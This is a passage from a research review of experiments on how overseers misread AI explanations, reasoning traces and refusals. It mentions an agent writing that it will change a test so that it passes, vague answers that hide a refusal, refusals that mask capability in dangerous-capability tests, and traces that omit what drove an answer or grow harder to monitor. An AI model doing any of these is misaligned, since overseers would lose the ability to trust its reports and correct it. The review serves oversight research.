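If the model writes an equally good argument for every answer, the correct figure is still 70%, and the overseer should have checked. They misread the argument, even if they understood every sentence, because they took its existence as evidence for the answer.

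Higher agreement does not by itself show that explanations change beliefs, because people might defer to the AI without reading them. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. In these, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they had used them to skim the text faster. Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. Most of them had adopted Theta's answer, so they were evidently surer that it was right.

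People can also mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one participant saw a chart in which the model predicted higher incomes for widowed people. The chart showed only how the model treated widowed people, but the participant took it as a fact about them and approved of the model because widowed people are more likely to inherit. The data scientist who accepted the jump at age 38 also took the model's behaviour as a fact about the world, but without finding a reason for it.

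A faithful explanation does not prevent this mistake. Suppose a lending model accurately reports that it rejected an applicant mainly because of their postcode. A loan officer who concludes that people from that area seldom repay has treated a fact about the model's behavior as evidence that the model is right. The officer should instead have asked whether the postcode deserved so much weight.

The reverse confusion occurs with written reasons. One of Theta's users complained that one-sentence answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion". The longer answers didn't explain that either. They argued for an answer that the researchers had supplied in advance. A reader who takes such an argument as a record of the model's reasoning may believe that they have inspected the process when they have only read a case for the result. (Text that a model writes before its answer raises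 a different question, since it may have helped to produce the answer.)

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Fok and Weld reply in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to be sure. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works even if the AI didn't reach its answer by tracing that path, so an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

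Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and by whether people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. People with the AI did better in all five results with checkable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's answers and confidence had been enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld devised it to explain results that were already known, and five successes are few.

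In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the risk of accepting it. On this account, an explanation that takes as much effort to check as the task itself gives people no reason to change their behaviour. The researchers tested this in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard, but not when they were easy. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when a right answer paid more.

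Making answers easier to check can protect even an overseer who misreads the model. In the running example, the overseer who thinks every answer is 90% likely to be right accepts everything and loses 1.2 per answer. If an explanation reduces the effort of a check from 1 to 0.2 and the check still finds every error, any answer less than 95% likely to be right is worth checking. The same overseer would then check everything and lose only 0.2 per answer, even though they still can't tell a hedged answer from a plain one.

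Few decisions are as easy to check as a path through a maze. Highlighting the facts that led a model to predict that a defendant will reoffend does not show whether the prediction is correct. Even in a maze, an explanation is better for confirming that there is a way out than for confirming that there is none, because a path that runs into a wall doesn't rule out other paths.

People also have to do the checking. A rough division was enough to refute the Brazil explanation, yet most people who saw one of the three contradictory explanations still agreed with the wrong answer. Similarly, Theta offered links with four of each person's eight answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and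 they spent about twice as long on a question, so checking was still slow even with links.

### Asking for the reader's own answer first

Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by having them wait to see its explanation or asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) called such measures "cognitive forcing functions" and found that they reduced overreliance more than showing explanations alone did.

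However, people tended to perform better with the versions of the system that they liked and trusted less. The measures mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the measures also made people less likely to accept correct advice. People may therefore have become more willing to reject advice without getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

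In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, about 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they learned that a model would help them. They then saw the model's prediction beside their own estimate and could revise it. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes as much as people who didn't, probably because making their own estimates had drawn their attention to the odd layouts. But this comparison is between separate experiments that also differed in other ways, so estimating prices first may not fully explain the different result.

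The order may matter less once an overseer knows the model well. In a pilot for that experiment, people estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the simple formula with earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, apparently because they had started to price apartments the way the model did. Someone who has worked with the same model for months might likewise repeat its mistakes in a supposedly independent answer.

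Answering first also takes time, and Bansal and colleagues warn that this may cancel any speed gained by using the AI. Estimating a price takes only a moment, but a programmer who had to write a 200-line patch before reading the agent's version would have little use for the agent. It might be quicker to have the programmer list beforehand which files the change should touch and which tests it should pass, then compare the agent's explanation with that list.

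## Experiments on reasoning traces

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace can shape the answer, which a justification written afterwards cannot do. An overseer might read a trace to check the work, looking for a step that is wrong. Or they might want to know what led the model to its conclusion, for instance whether a coding agent deleted a file because of an outdated comment. People seem to be fairly good at checking short traces and very poor at working out which sentence led to which. (A trace may also leave out what drove the answer, and Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that models seldom admit to following a reason planted in their own trace, but those are faults of the message.)

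### Which sentence led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced a later one. They first measured the influence itself with a removal test:

1. Choose a target sentence in a trace that a model has written.
2. Delete one earlier sentence, leaving the question and all the other earlier sentences in place.
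3. Have the model write the next sentence again from the shortened text.
4. Compare the new sentence with the original. If the meaning has changed, the target depended on the deleted sentence.

Write M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) for the sentence that model M produces after question q and the first t − 1 sentences of the trace. The target sₜ depends on an earlier sentence s꜀ if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

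where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The model always took its most likely next word, so chance played no part and any difference came from the deletion. A second model scored how similar the two sentences were. Levy and colleagues counted a score of 2 or less out of 10 as a change and a score of 8 or more as no change, and left out everything between. The test can't cover the sentence just before the target, because a model that loses the last sentence simply writes it again.

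The traces came from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solving 15 school maths problems. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. People who had a technical background, had more experience of AI or took longer did no better.

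In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model must work out the weekly distance. The trace begins with the fact that James is doing sprints (option A) and then restates the numbers, including the 60 metres (option B). A sentence about the goal follows, then "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" (option C) and "First, let's understand the components here" (option D). The next sentence repeats that James does three sprints per session. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters."

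The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious source of the 60 metres. Deleting B made no real difference, presumably because the question also gives the length of a sprint. C contains no facts, but it led the model to go on listing the facts instead of starting to plan. Without C, the model wrote a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find".

Participants often agreed on the wrong sentence. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option, and that option was correct 10 times. The paper's results correctly give this as 40%, but the abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. Random guessing would get 10 or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time, so even these shared choices were not clearly better than chance.

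Accuracy also depended on the model. Participants correctly answered 38% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% of those about Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score was below chance, which suggests that the tempting sentence in those traces often made no difference.

### What the removal test leaves out

A reader can fail this test and still follow the argument. In another problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. In the target sentence, the model multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep, which is a premise of the multiplication. But the trace repeats that premise just before the target, so deleting the earlier copy changed nothing. The correct answer was the sentence about Seattle's 20 sheep. The removal test deletes one sentence at a time, so it can miss any sentence whose content appears elsewhere,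 and traces on short problems often repeat content.

In other cases the deletion changed little more than phrasing. In one trace, the model wrote that it would calculate 25% of 16, stated that 25% is a quarter, and divided 16 by 4. Without the first statement, the model began a sentence that took 25% of 16 directly, which is the same calculation. Most participants got this question right, but those who got it wrong may have understood all the mathematics.

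In a third example, a trace correctly prices 16 glasses at $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" That sentence depended on the trace's opening, "Okay, let's see." Without the opening, the model went straight to its conclusion. Most participants had chosen a sentence that calculated the discounted price. The argument for $64 is the same either way, but an overseer may well care whether a model double-checks its work, and a reader cannot see that the check depended on a stock phrase 17 sentences earlier.

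The test also doesn't measure how strong an influence is. Suppose a model gives one opening word a probability of 51% and another 49%. Because the model always picks the likelier word, a deletion that shifts two points from the first to the second may change the whole sentence. But a deletion that cut an opening word's probability from 99% to 60% would leave the sentence unchanged. The first deletion would count as decisive and the second as irrelevant, although the second affected the model much more.

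It also does not measure any effect on the final answer. Weiyan Shi and co-workers found in 2025 that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal influence on the models' answers to maths questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* If a reader is wrong about what led to one of those steps, the mistake has little bearing on the answer.

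Whether participants misread the traces depends on what a trace is meant to convey. Levy and colleagues treat it as a record of what influenced what, and by that standard 29% is a very poor result. They argue that readers who can't identify these dependencies can't rely on the trace to explain how the model reached its conclusion. If a trace is instead meant to convey an argument, readers need to see how the premises support the conclusion, which Levy and colleagues didn't test.

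That argument is strongest for an overseer who wants to steer the model, because someone who edits the sentence they think caused a bad decision will often edit the wrong one. It is much weaker for an overseer looking for a stated bad intention. If a coding agent writes "I'll change the test so that it passes", the overseer has reason to stop it, whichever earlier sentence prompted the idea. School maths problems give a model little occasion to write anything like that, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would notice it.

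### Finding a planted error

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked people to look for mistakes instead. They had GPT-5 solve maths, logic and factual problems in six formats:

- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning
- plain steps, written in response to "let's think step by step"
- several separate attempts, with the most common answer
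- a plan, followed by its execution
- a series of smaller problems, solved in order
- a general template from a library of methods, applied to the problem

Of 140 problems, the researchers kept the 27 on which all six trace formats led to the right answer. For nine of these, they made versions of some traces with one planted error each, such as a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem. Fifty people recruited in university classes each looked for errors in all six formats of one problem, some with a planted error and some without.

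| Format | Rated most helpful overall | Error located, when the reader chose a step | Error located, all faulty traces | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Several attempts | 0% | 30 of 41 (73%) | 30 of 46 (65%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Direct answer | 6% | 15 of 25 (60%) | 15 of 26 (58%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
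| Plan | 26% | 12 of 21 (57%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Template | 14% | 12 of 23 (52%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

With plain steps, readers blamed the right step in 95.5% of the faulty traces where they blamed a particular step. Including the faulty traces where readers saw no error or couldn't decide lowers the figure to 88%, still the highest of the six formats. In every format, readers suspected an error in at least 92% of the faulty traces. The formats differed mainly in how often readers then blamed the right step.

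The cells in this table are small. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% differ by three traces, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some of these readers may only have been unsure. The advantage of plain steps over plans in locating errors (21 of 22 against 12 of 21) is much less likely to be due to chance, but plain steps were not clearly better than the smaller problems. The planted errors also differed across formats, since only the smaller-problem and template formats had any on the factual problems.

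Readers' preferences were a poor guide to their performance. Plans were the most popular format overall, but readers who saw one often blamed the wrong step. When asked which format best helped them evaluate a solution critically, 16 of the 50 readers chose the smaller problems, more than chose any other format. Readers did locate most of the errors in that format, but it also had the highest rate of false alarms.

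The false alarms would matter less than some other mistakes. If every false alarm in the running example led to a needless check, moving from the lowest false-alarm rate in the table to the highest would add about 0.09 to the loss per answer, whereas overlooking all the hedges added 0.5.

Real oversight would also be harder than this task. Participants saw six solutions to the same problem, so they could find errors by comparing them. The traces averaged fewer than four steps. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its raw reasoning, so these steps were text it wrote for display.

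These findings are consistent with the removal test. A reader can find a planted error by comparing a step with the problem or redoing the arithmetic. If the trace about James gave the length of a sprint as 80 metres, a reader could see that this conflicted with the question without knowing why the model had mentioned the length there. To find an influence, the reader would have to know what the model would have written without a given sentence, and the text doesn't contain that information. The same is true of the path drawn through Fok and Weld's maze.

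On a separate problem, Lim and colleagues asked the same participants which step contributed most to the answer and which introduced an important supporting fact. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, participants shown plain steps scored 0.30 on the most important step and only 0.07 on the supporting one. People can therefore be good at finding errors in a format without agreeing on which of its steps matter.

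### Summaries and full traces

Most people who use commercial models never see a raw trace. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has kept its models' raw traces private since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. Users get at most a summary, which is easy to mistake for the trace itself. After an OpenAI model solved a well-known geometry problem in 2026, the company released a rewritten summary that two human experts had produced with the help of another model, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine, "We have released the chain of thought."

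A summary rewords a reasoning trace before the overseer reads it. Whoever writes the summary decides what to leave out, and false starts and moments of doubt are obvious things to cut. An overseer who mistakes the summary for the complete trace may then read the absence of doubt as confidence.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 participants each answer ten logical reasoning questions like those in the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that got five of the ten right. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a short summary of the reasoning with each answer, and the third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

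| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust slightly, by about a fifth of a point, without improving people's accuracy. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because GPT-5 produced the answers for both groups. People who saw summaries spent an average of 59 minutes on the study, compared with 43 minutes for those who saw only answers, although part of the extra time went on additional rating questions.

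Participants with full traces did significantly worse than both other groups. But GPT-5 doesn't provide full traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They chose questions on which the two models scored equally well, but the models may still have differed in style or the kinds of mistakes they made. The button was another difference. It should have encouraged people to think for themselves before seeing the answer, but some may have misjudged from the trace what the answer would be. The lower score therefore can't be attributed to the length of the traces alone.

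All three groups overestimated their own scores by about two questions, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for an accurate estimate. People who scored higher did not give significantly higher estimates in any group. These estimates show how participants misjudged themselves rather than the model. The closest measure of misreading the model is their confidence in its answer, which they rated after each trace or summary. These ratings averaged 78 out of 100 with full traces and 77 with summaries, for a model that was right half the time.

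The researchers deliberately included some questions that the AI got wrong, which may explain part of that gap, as it may in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. The group that saw only answers didn't give this rating, so the traces may not have raised confidence in the model.

Seeing the traces did not make people measurably better at telling when their own answers were right, though it should have if they had used the traces to judge the model's answers. Their confidence in their own answers had an average AUC of 0.59 with the model's answers alone, 0.59 with summaries and 0.56 with full traces, and these figures don't differ significantly. Kim and colleagues found much the same with written explanations.

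Participants' comments suggest that many of them hardly used the reasoning. In the full-trace group, 35% described the AI as their main source of answers, and one said they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 21% worked out their own answer first and compared it with the model's reasoning. In the summary group, 28% described the AI as their main source and 29% worked out their own answer first. Some of the effect of full traces therefore probably comes from people copying answers without reading the trace, rather than from misreading it.

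### Traces rewritten for users

A different layout might help if ordinary traces are badly suited to readers. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model divide its solution into self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, premises and a result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it drew on. If they found a mistake, they could comment on that step, and the model would redo the solution from there.

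In the experiment, 80 people checked Llama 3.3's solutions to four school maths problems. Two of the solutions were right and two were wrong. Of the 80 people, 37 saw the new format and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step solutions.

| | New format | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
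| Wrong solutions put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format significantly easier and more useful, but they did not judge or correct solutions any better. Both averages were lower than with ordinary steps, though not significantly. The last row of the table covers only people who recognised at least one wrong solution, which was 13 of the 37 people with the new format (35%) and 24 of the 43 with ordinary steps (56%). A gap of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the rewritten traces made errors harder to spot, and it doesn't suggest that they made errors easier to spot.

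Schröppel suspects that length was the problem. The rewritten solutions were about three times as long as ordinary ones because each step repeated the context it needed. Participants in Lim and colleagues' experiment also liked more structured formats but did no better with them. A developer who chose a trace format by asking users which one they preferred could easily choose one that makes errors harder to find.

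The clickable links also wouldn't solve the problem that Levy and colleagues identified, because they show which earlier steps the model has labelled as premises. The removal test traced the check on the price of the glasses to "Okay, let's see", which no sensible labelling would list as a premise.

### Traces that are hard to read

People find some raw traces very hard to read, a more basic problem that the experiments with short, tidy solutions avoid. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 with summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and correct step-by-step solutions generated by a program. Readers rated the raw traces the least predictable, comprehensible and faithful, and the most mentally demanding, effortful and frustrating. They found the program's solutions easiest to follow.

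The order was reversed when the traces were used to train other models. Models trained on the raw traces became the most accurate, and those trained on the program's solutions improved least. A developer who selects traces only for how well they improve a model therefore has no reason to expect them to be readable, and may get ones that are hard to read.

These ratings cover only one model, which is now old. Schröppel's participants rated a format highly for ease of use even though it didn't help them, so people may not understand a trace that feels comprehensible to them. Testing whether readers can find a planted error in a raw trace, or correctly say what the model plans to do next, would measure legibility better. Lim and colleagues ran a test similar to the first, but with traces of about four steps.

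In Fernandes and colleagues' study, about one in ten participants given full traces described them as a burden, and one asked the AI to "dumb it down". Another said the responses were "so incredibly long" that reading them thoroughly would take too much time. Such readers may skim and miss important details, like the overseer who misses the words "I ran" in a report on software tests. Traces often contain ideas that the model later drops, so a skimmer could miss the correction and mistake an abandoned plan for the final one.

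A short reasoning trace can mislead overseers by making a hard problem look easy. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A short trace from such a model may be incomplete even if every step in it is correct. Readers are used to people who show their working on hard problems and skip it on easy ones. If they expect the same of the model, they will take a short trace as a sign that the problem was simple, and may decide that it doesn't need a second look.

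## Experiments, votes and interviews on refusals

When a model replies "I can't help with that", the overseer learns that no answer is coming but not why. The overseer needs to know why, because each of the four possible reasons calls for a different next step.

| True reason | What would get an answer |
|---|---|
| Lack of ability | A new tool or a stronger model |
| Lack of knowledge | The missing information |
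| A rule | Permission from whoever set the rule |
| An ethical judgement | A different purpose, or a changed request |

Confusing these reasons can spoil a capability test. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about dangerous pathogens and will demand extra safeguards if it can answer half of them. The model answers 40, gets 30 of those right, and replies "I can't help with that" to the other 60. The tester assumes the model can't answer those 60, records a score of 30% and asks for no extra safeguards. But if a rule caused the refusals, the model might know all 60 answers, and it could have scored as high as 90%. Anyone who later found a way around the rule could then have a far more capable model than the tester reported.

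Leaving out the refusals would give a score of 75%, which is correct only if the refused questions were no harder than the others. Assuming that the model knew the answer to every question it refused would also be a mistake, and could lead the tester to restrict a model that knows very little.

The wording is part of the problem, since "can't" fits all four reasons. But if this model uses the phrase only for requests its rules forbid, the phrase has a consistent meaning, and the tester has misread it.

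Early work on classifying refusals often dealt only with what a model should not do and left out what it cannot do. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a 2024 workshop paper, covered both kinds in one scheme of 16 categories. It came with more than 8,400 human-labelled examples from public training data and a model trained to classify new refusals.

### The reasons models give

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 16 models the same 200 harmful requests, which covered 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime and self-harm. The models declined 77% of the time, and GPT-5.5 sorted these refusals by stated reason. On a sample that two of the researchers had also coded, GPT-5.5 chose the same reason they did in 72 of 77 cases.

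The models gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, in 70% of refusals and no reason in 23%. They cited their own rules in 6% and a lack of ability or knowledge in 1%. Most models mainly gave ethical reasons, but three mainly gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

The 1% comes from requests that developers train models to decline, so it doesn't show that inability is rare in general. The mix of refusals is different when people ask whatever they like. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) classified nearly 100,000 replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies to their own prompt. Of those replies, 3.2% were refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, and 2.7% were ethical refusals.

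The likely meaning of an unexplained refusal depends on the question. A model that refuses to give today's gold price probably can't look it up, while one that refuses a question about pathogens is more likely unwilling to answer. Tests of dangerous capabilities consist of questions like the one about pathogens, so a tester who assumes that a refusal shows inability is probably wrong.

A model's stated reason for refusing may also differ from its true one. It might cite harm when it actually refused because of an instruction from the company that runs it. An overseer who believed the stated reason would have understood the explanation correctly, but the explanation itself would be unfaithful. Li and colleagues coded only what the models wrote. In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the response and returned an error, so there was no message from the model to interpret.

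### Dislike of refusals

Most research on how people respond to refusals measures whether they like them. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran one study on refusals due to technical limitations and another on refusals for policy reasons. Both compared four styles: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. People found the brief denials the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diverting style.

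In Pasch's data, where people could choose an answer over a refusal, ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. Technical refusals won 16% and ethical refusals only 8%. Pasch concludes that users are especially dissatisfied when a model declines on ethical grounds.

But the scheme's own example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking. This gives no reason, ethical or otherwise. Some of the extra penalty may therefore be for brevity, which Wester and colleagues also found people disliked. The prompts that drew ethical refusals also differed from those that drew technical ones.

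Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 38% of their comparisons, slightly more than ordinary answers. Voters seem to have minded getting no answer much more than hearing an ethical concern. They could have voted this way without misunderstanding the refusals, since someone who knew exactly why one model wouldn't explain how to pick a lock could still prefer the model that did.

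*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals directly with false answers. Each of the 599 participants saw 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health and law, along with the replies of a supposed AI system. The system refused either none, two or four of the questions. When it refused, some groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also saw a reason, which was that the relevant information was either insufficient or conflicting. Half of the answers it did give were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

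| Refusals out of 18 | Reason given | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2 | No | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 | Yes | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 | No | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 | Yes | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group, people rated their satisfaction with false answers at least a full point higher than their satisfaction with refusals. Giving a reason for the refusals made them more acceptable when there were two, but had no significant effect when there were four.

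Participants also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, at about 3.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9. A rating of 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, so participants had doubts about these answers without knowing that they were false. They still preferred them to refusals, since an answer that might be right can seem better than none, especially when nothing depends on it. An overseer who loses four times as much from accepting an error as from checking an answer should be much less tolerant of doubtful answers.

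The participants did not object to refusals in principle. Asked afterwards whether it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information, they agreed, with an average of 4.1 out of 5. The groups also gave their systems similar overall ratings, whether or not the system had refused anything. People can evidently approve of a practice and still be annoyed each time it affects them. (If developers train a model on ratings of single replies, the annoyance is what counts.)

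People who strongly prefer definite answers were an exception, rating the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that sometimes refused. They were also worse at telling its true answers from its false ones, so a model's errors may be most likely to mislead the users who most want it to answer everything.

### Refusals that readers may not notice

People can also like a refusal better when it doesn't look like a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people each put eight questions to chatbots, half for a harmless purpose and half for a malicious one. The researchers assigned the purposes, such as collecting classic jokes for a book or finding jokes to offend people with. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles. The table shows how far each style's average rating fell below that of a full answer, on scales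 from 1 to 7.

| Style of reply | How far it complied | Satisfaction | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −4.18 | −3.45 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.39 | −2.68 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with an offer of related help | −3.13 | −2.74 | −1.77 |
| Vague answer | −1.34 | −1.41 | −0.94 |

The vague answer covers the topic only in general terms and gives no sign that specifics are being withheld. Zheng and colleagues call this style "partial compliance" and recommend it because people preferred it to every other kind of refusal. The assigned purpose barely affected the ratings.

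This recommendation is worrying for an overseer. People thought the vague answer came much closer to doing what they had asked than any open refusal did. They also rated it about as transparent as a refusal that gave a reason, although it concealed the refusal. The fault is in the wording, which hides what the model is doing, so readers who take the answer for the model's best effort haven't misread it.

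In the pathogen test, a vague answer would be worse than "I can't help with that", because the tester would mark it as ignorance and no odd wording would prompt them to check again. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a refusal informs the reader. But concealed refusals may be uncommon after openly harmful requests, because Li and colleagues found that 90% of refusals in their data were explicit.

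### Refusals during mental health support

Misunderstanding a refusal could do more harm when the reader is in distress. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Respondents to the survey read accounts of refusals and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

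Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. This gap is small next to the standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.9, so the groups may not really differ. Both averages are probably too low for refusals in general, because the accounts came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. Across both groups, people expected better effects in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49).

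In the interviews, professionals warned that users may expect support that the models aren't designed to give and end up disappointed. Both groups wanted systems to explain their limits early. This suggests that a misreading could start before the refusal, since someone who has come to treat a model as a confidant might take a general safety rule as a personal rejection.

However, a person who feels judged by a refusal may have read it correctly. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals in the suicide and self-harm category described the request or its intent as wrong. Other refusals, mostly of violent or sexual requests, expressed concern in a way that implied the user might be mentally ill. Li and colleagues suspect that such replies could provoke people, but they studied only the models' text and left readers' reactions to later work.

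### Refusals as evidence about other answers

An overseer can also use a model's refusals to judge the answers it does give. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. It refuses 20, including 16 it would have got wrong. Of the 80 answers it gives, 66 are right, or 82.5%. That is above the 75% threshold in the running example, so the overseer should accept these answers unchecked, at an average loss of 0.7 instead of 1.

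If the model refused 20 questions at random, only 70% of the remaining answers would be right, and the overseer should check them all. An overseer who mistook this model for the selective one would accept every answer and lose 1.2 per answer.

A model that refuses questions because it lacks the knowledge withholds some of its weakest answers, so the rest deserve more trust. If it refuses because a rule forbids questions about medicines, its answers about geography are no more likely to be right. An overseer who mistakes those refusals for caution will trust the geography answers too much.

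Nahar and colleagues tested whether people make this inference. They found that people rated answers about equally accurate, with no significant difference, whether or not the system had refused other questions. True answers averaged 3.98 from the system that never refused and 3.86 to 3.92 from the systems that did. False answers averaged 3.06 from the system that never refused and 3.05 to 3.16 from the others. The researchers conclude that users "do not automatically recognize caution as discernment".

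But these systems' refusals showed no discernment, because the researchers had rotated them across questions, so the system was no more likely to refuse a question that it would have got wrong. Half the answers were false in every group (9 of 18 without refusals, 8 of 16 with two and 7 of 14 with four). The refusals therefore gave participants no reason to trust the other answers more, and those who ignored them when judging those answers were right to do so.

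Participants couldn't have known this from the refusals. The stated reason, that the system "couldn't find sufficient relevant information", makes it sound selective, but the researchers had attached that reason without regard to what any model had found. People may have ignored the hint, or they may have noticed that many of the answers looked doubtful. The experiment can't show whether they would give a selective system the extra trust it deserves.

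### Testing whether readers find the true reason

Very little of this work tests whether readers can tell why a model refused. Zheng and colleagues asked people how far the chatbot had complied, but not why it hadn't complied further. Nahar and colleagues asked how confident the AI seemed, and Pasch had only votes. Kim and colleagues did ask people why medical answers were hedged, but the hedges were random, so there was no true reason to check the guesses against.

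A direct test would need refusals with known causes, and the remedies in the table at the start of this section suggest how to make them:

1. Choose a task that the model normally completes, such as summarising a company's payroll file.
2. Block it in one of four ways. Remove the tool that opens the file, withhold the file, add a rule against using payroll data, or give the request a harmful purpose such as blackmail.
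3. Confirm the cause by undoing that one change and checking that the model then does the task.
4. Show readers the request and the refusal, with or without the true reason, and have them divide 100 points among the four possible reasons.
5. Ask them separately what they would do next, whether they think the model could do the task, and how satisfied they are.

Readers could guess the ethical reason from the mention of blackmail, so another group should see only the request and be told that the model did not complete it. Comparing the groups would show what readers inferred from the refusal itself.

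When the refusal gives no reason, even a perfect reader can't be certain of the cause, so readers' points should be compared with how often the model uses that wording for each reason. If the model says "I can't help with that" because of a rule 80% of the time and because of a missing tool 20% of the time, a perfect reader would give those reasons 80 and 20 points. Someone who gave the missing tool 90 points would have misread the phrase, even if they were satisfied with it. Comparing the points with the satisfaction ratings would also show whether the people who dislike refusals are the ones who misunderstand them.

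The participants should include people who run capability tests, since their mistakes could affect which models companies release. A second part of the experiment could compare a system that refuses mainly the questions it would get wrong with one that refuses at random. If participants trusted both systems' answers equally, even after enough feedback to tell the systems apart, they would be checking many answers that they could safely accept.

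## Simulated oversight with honest AI advice

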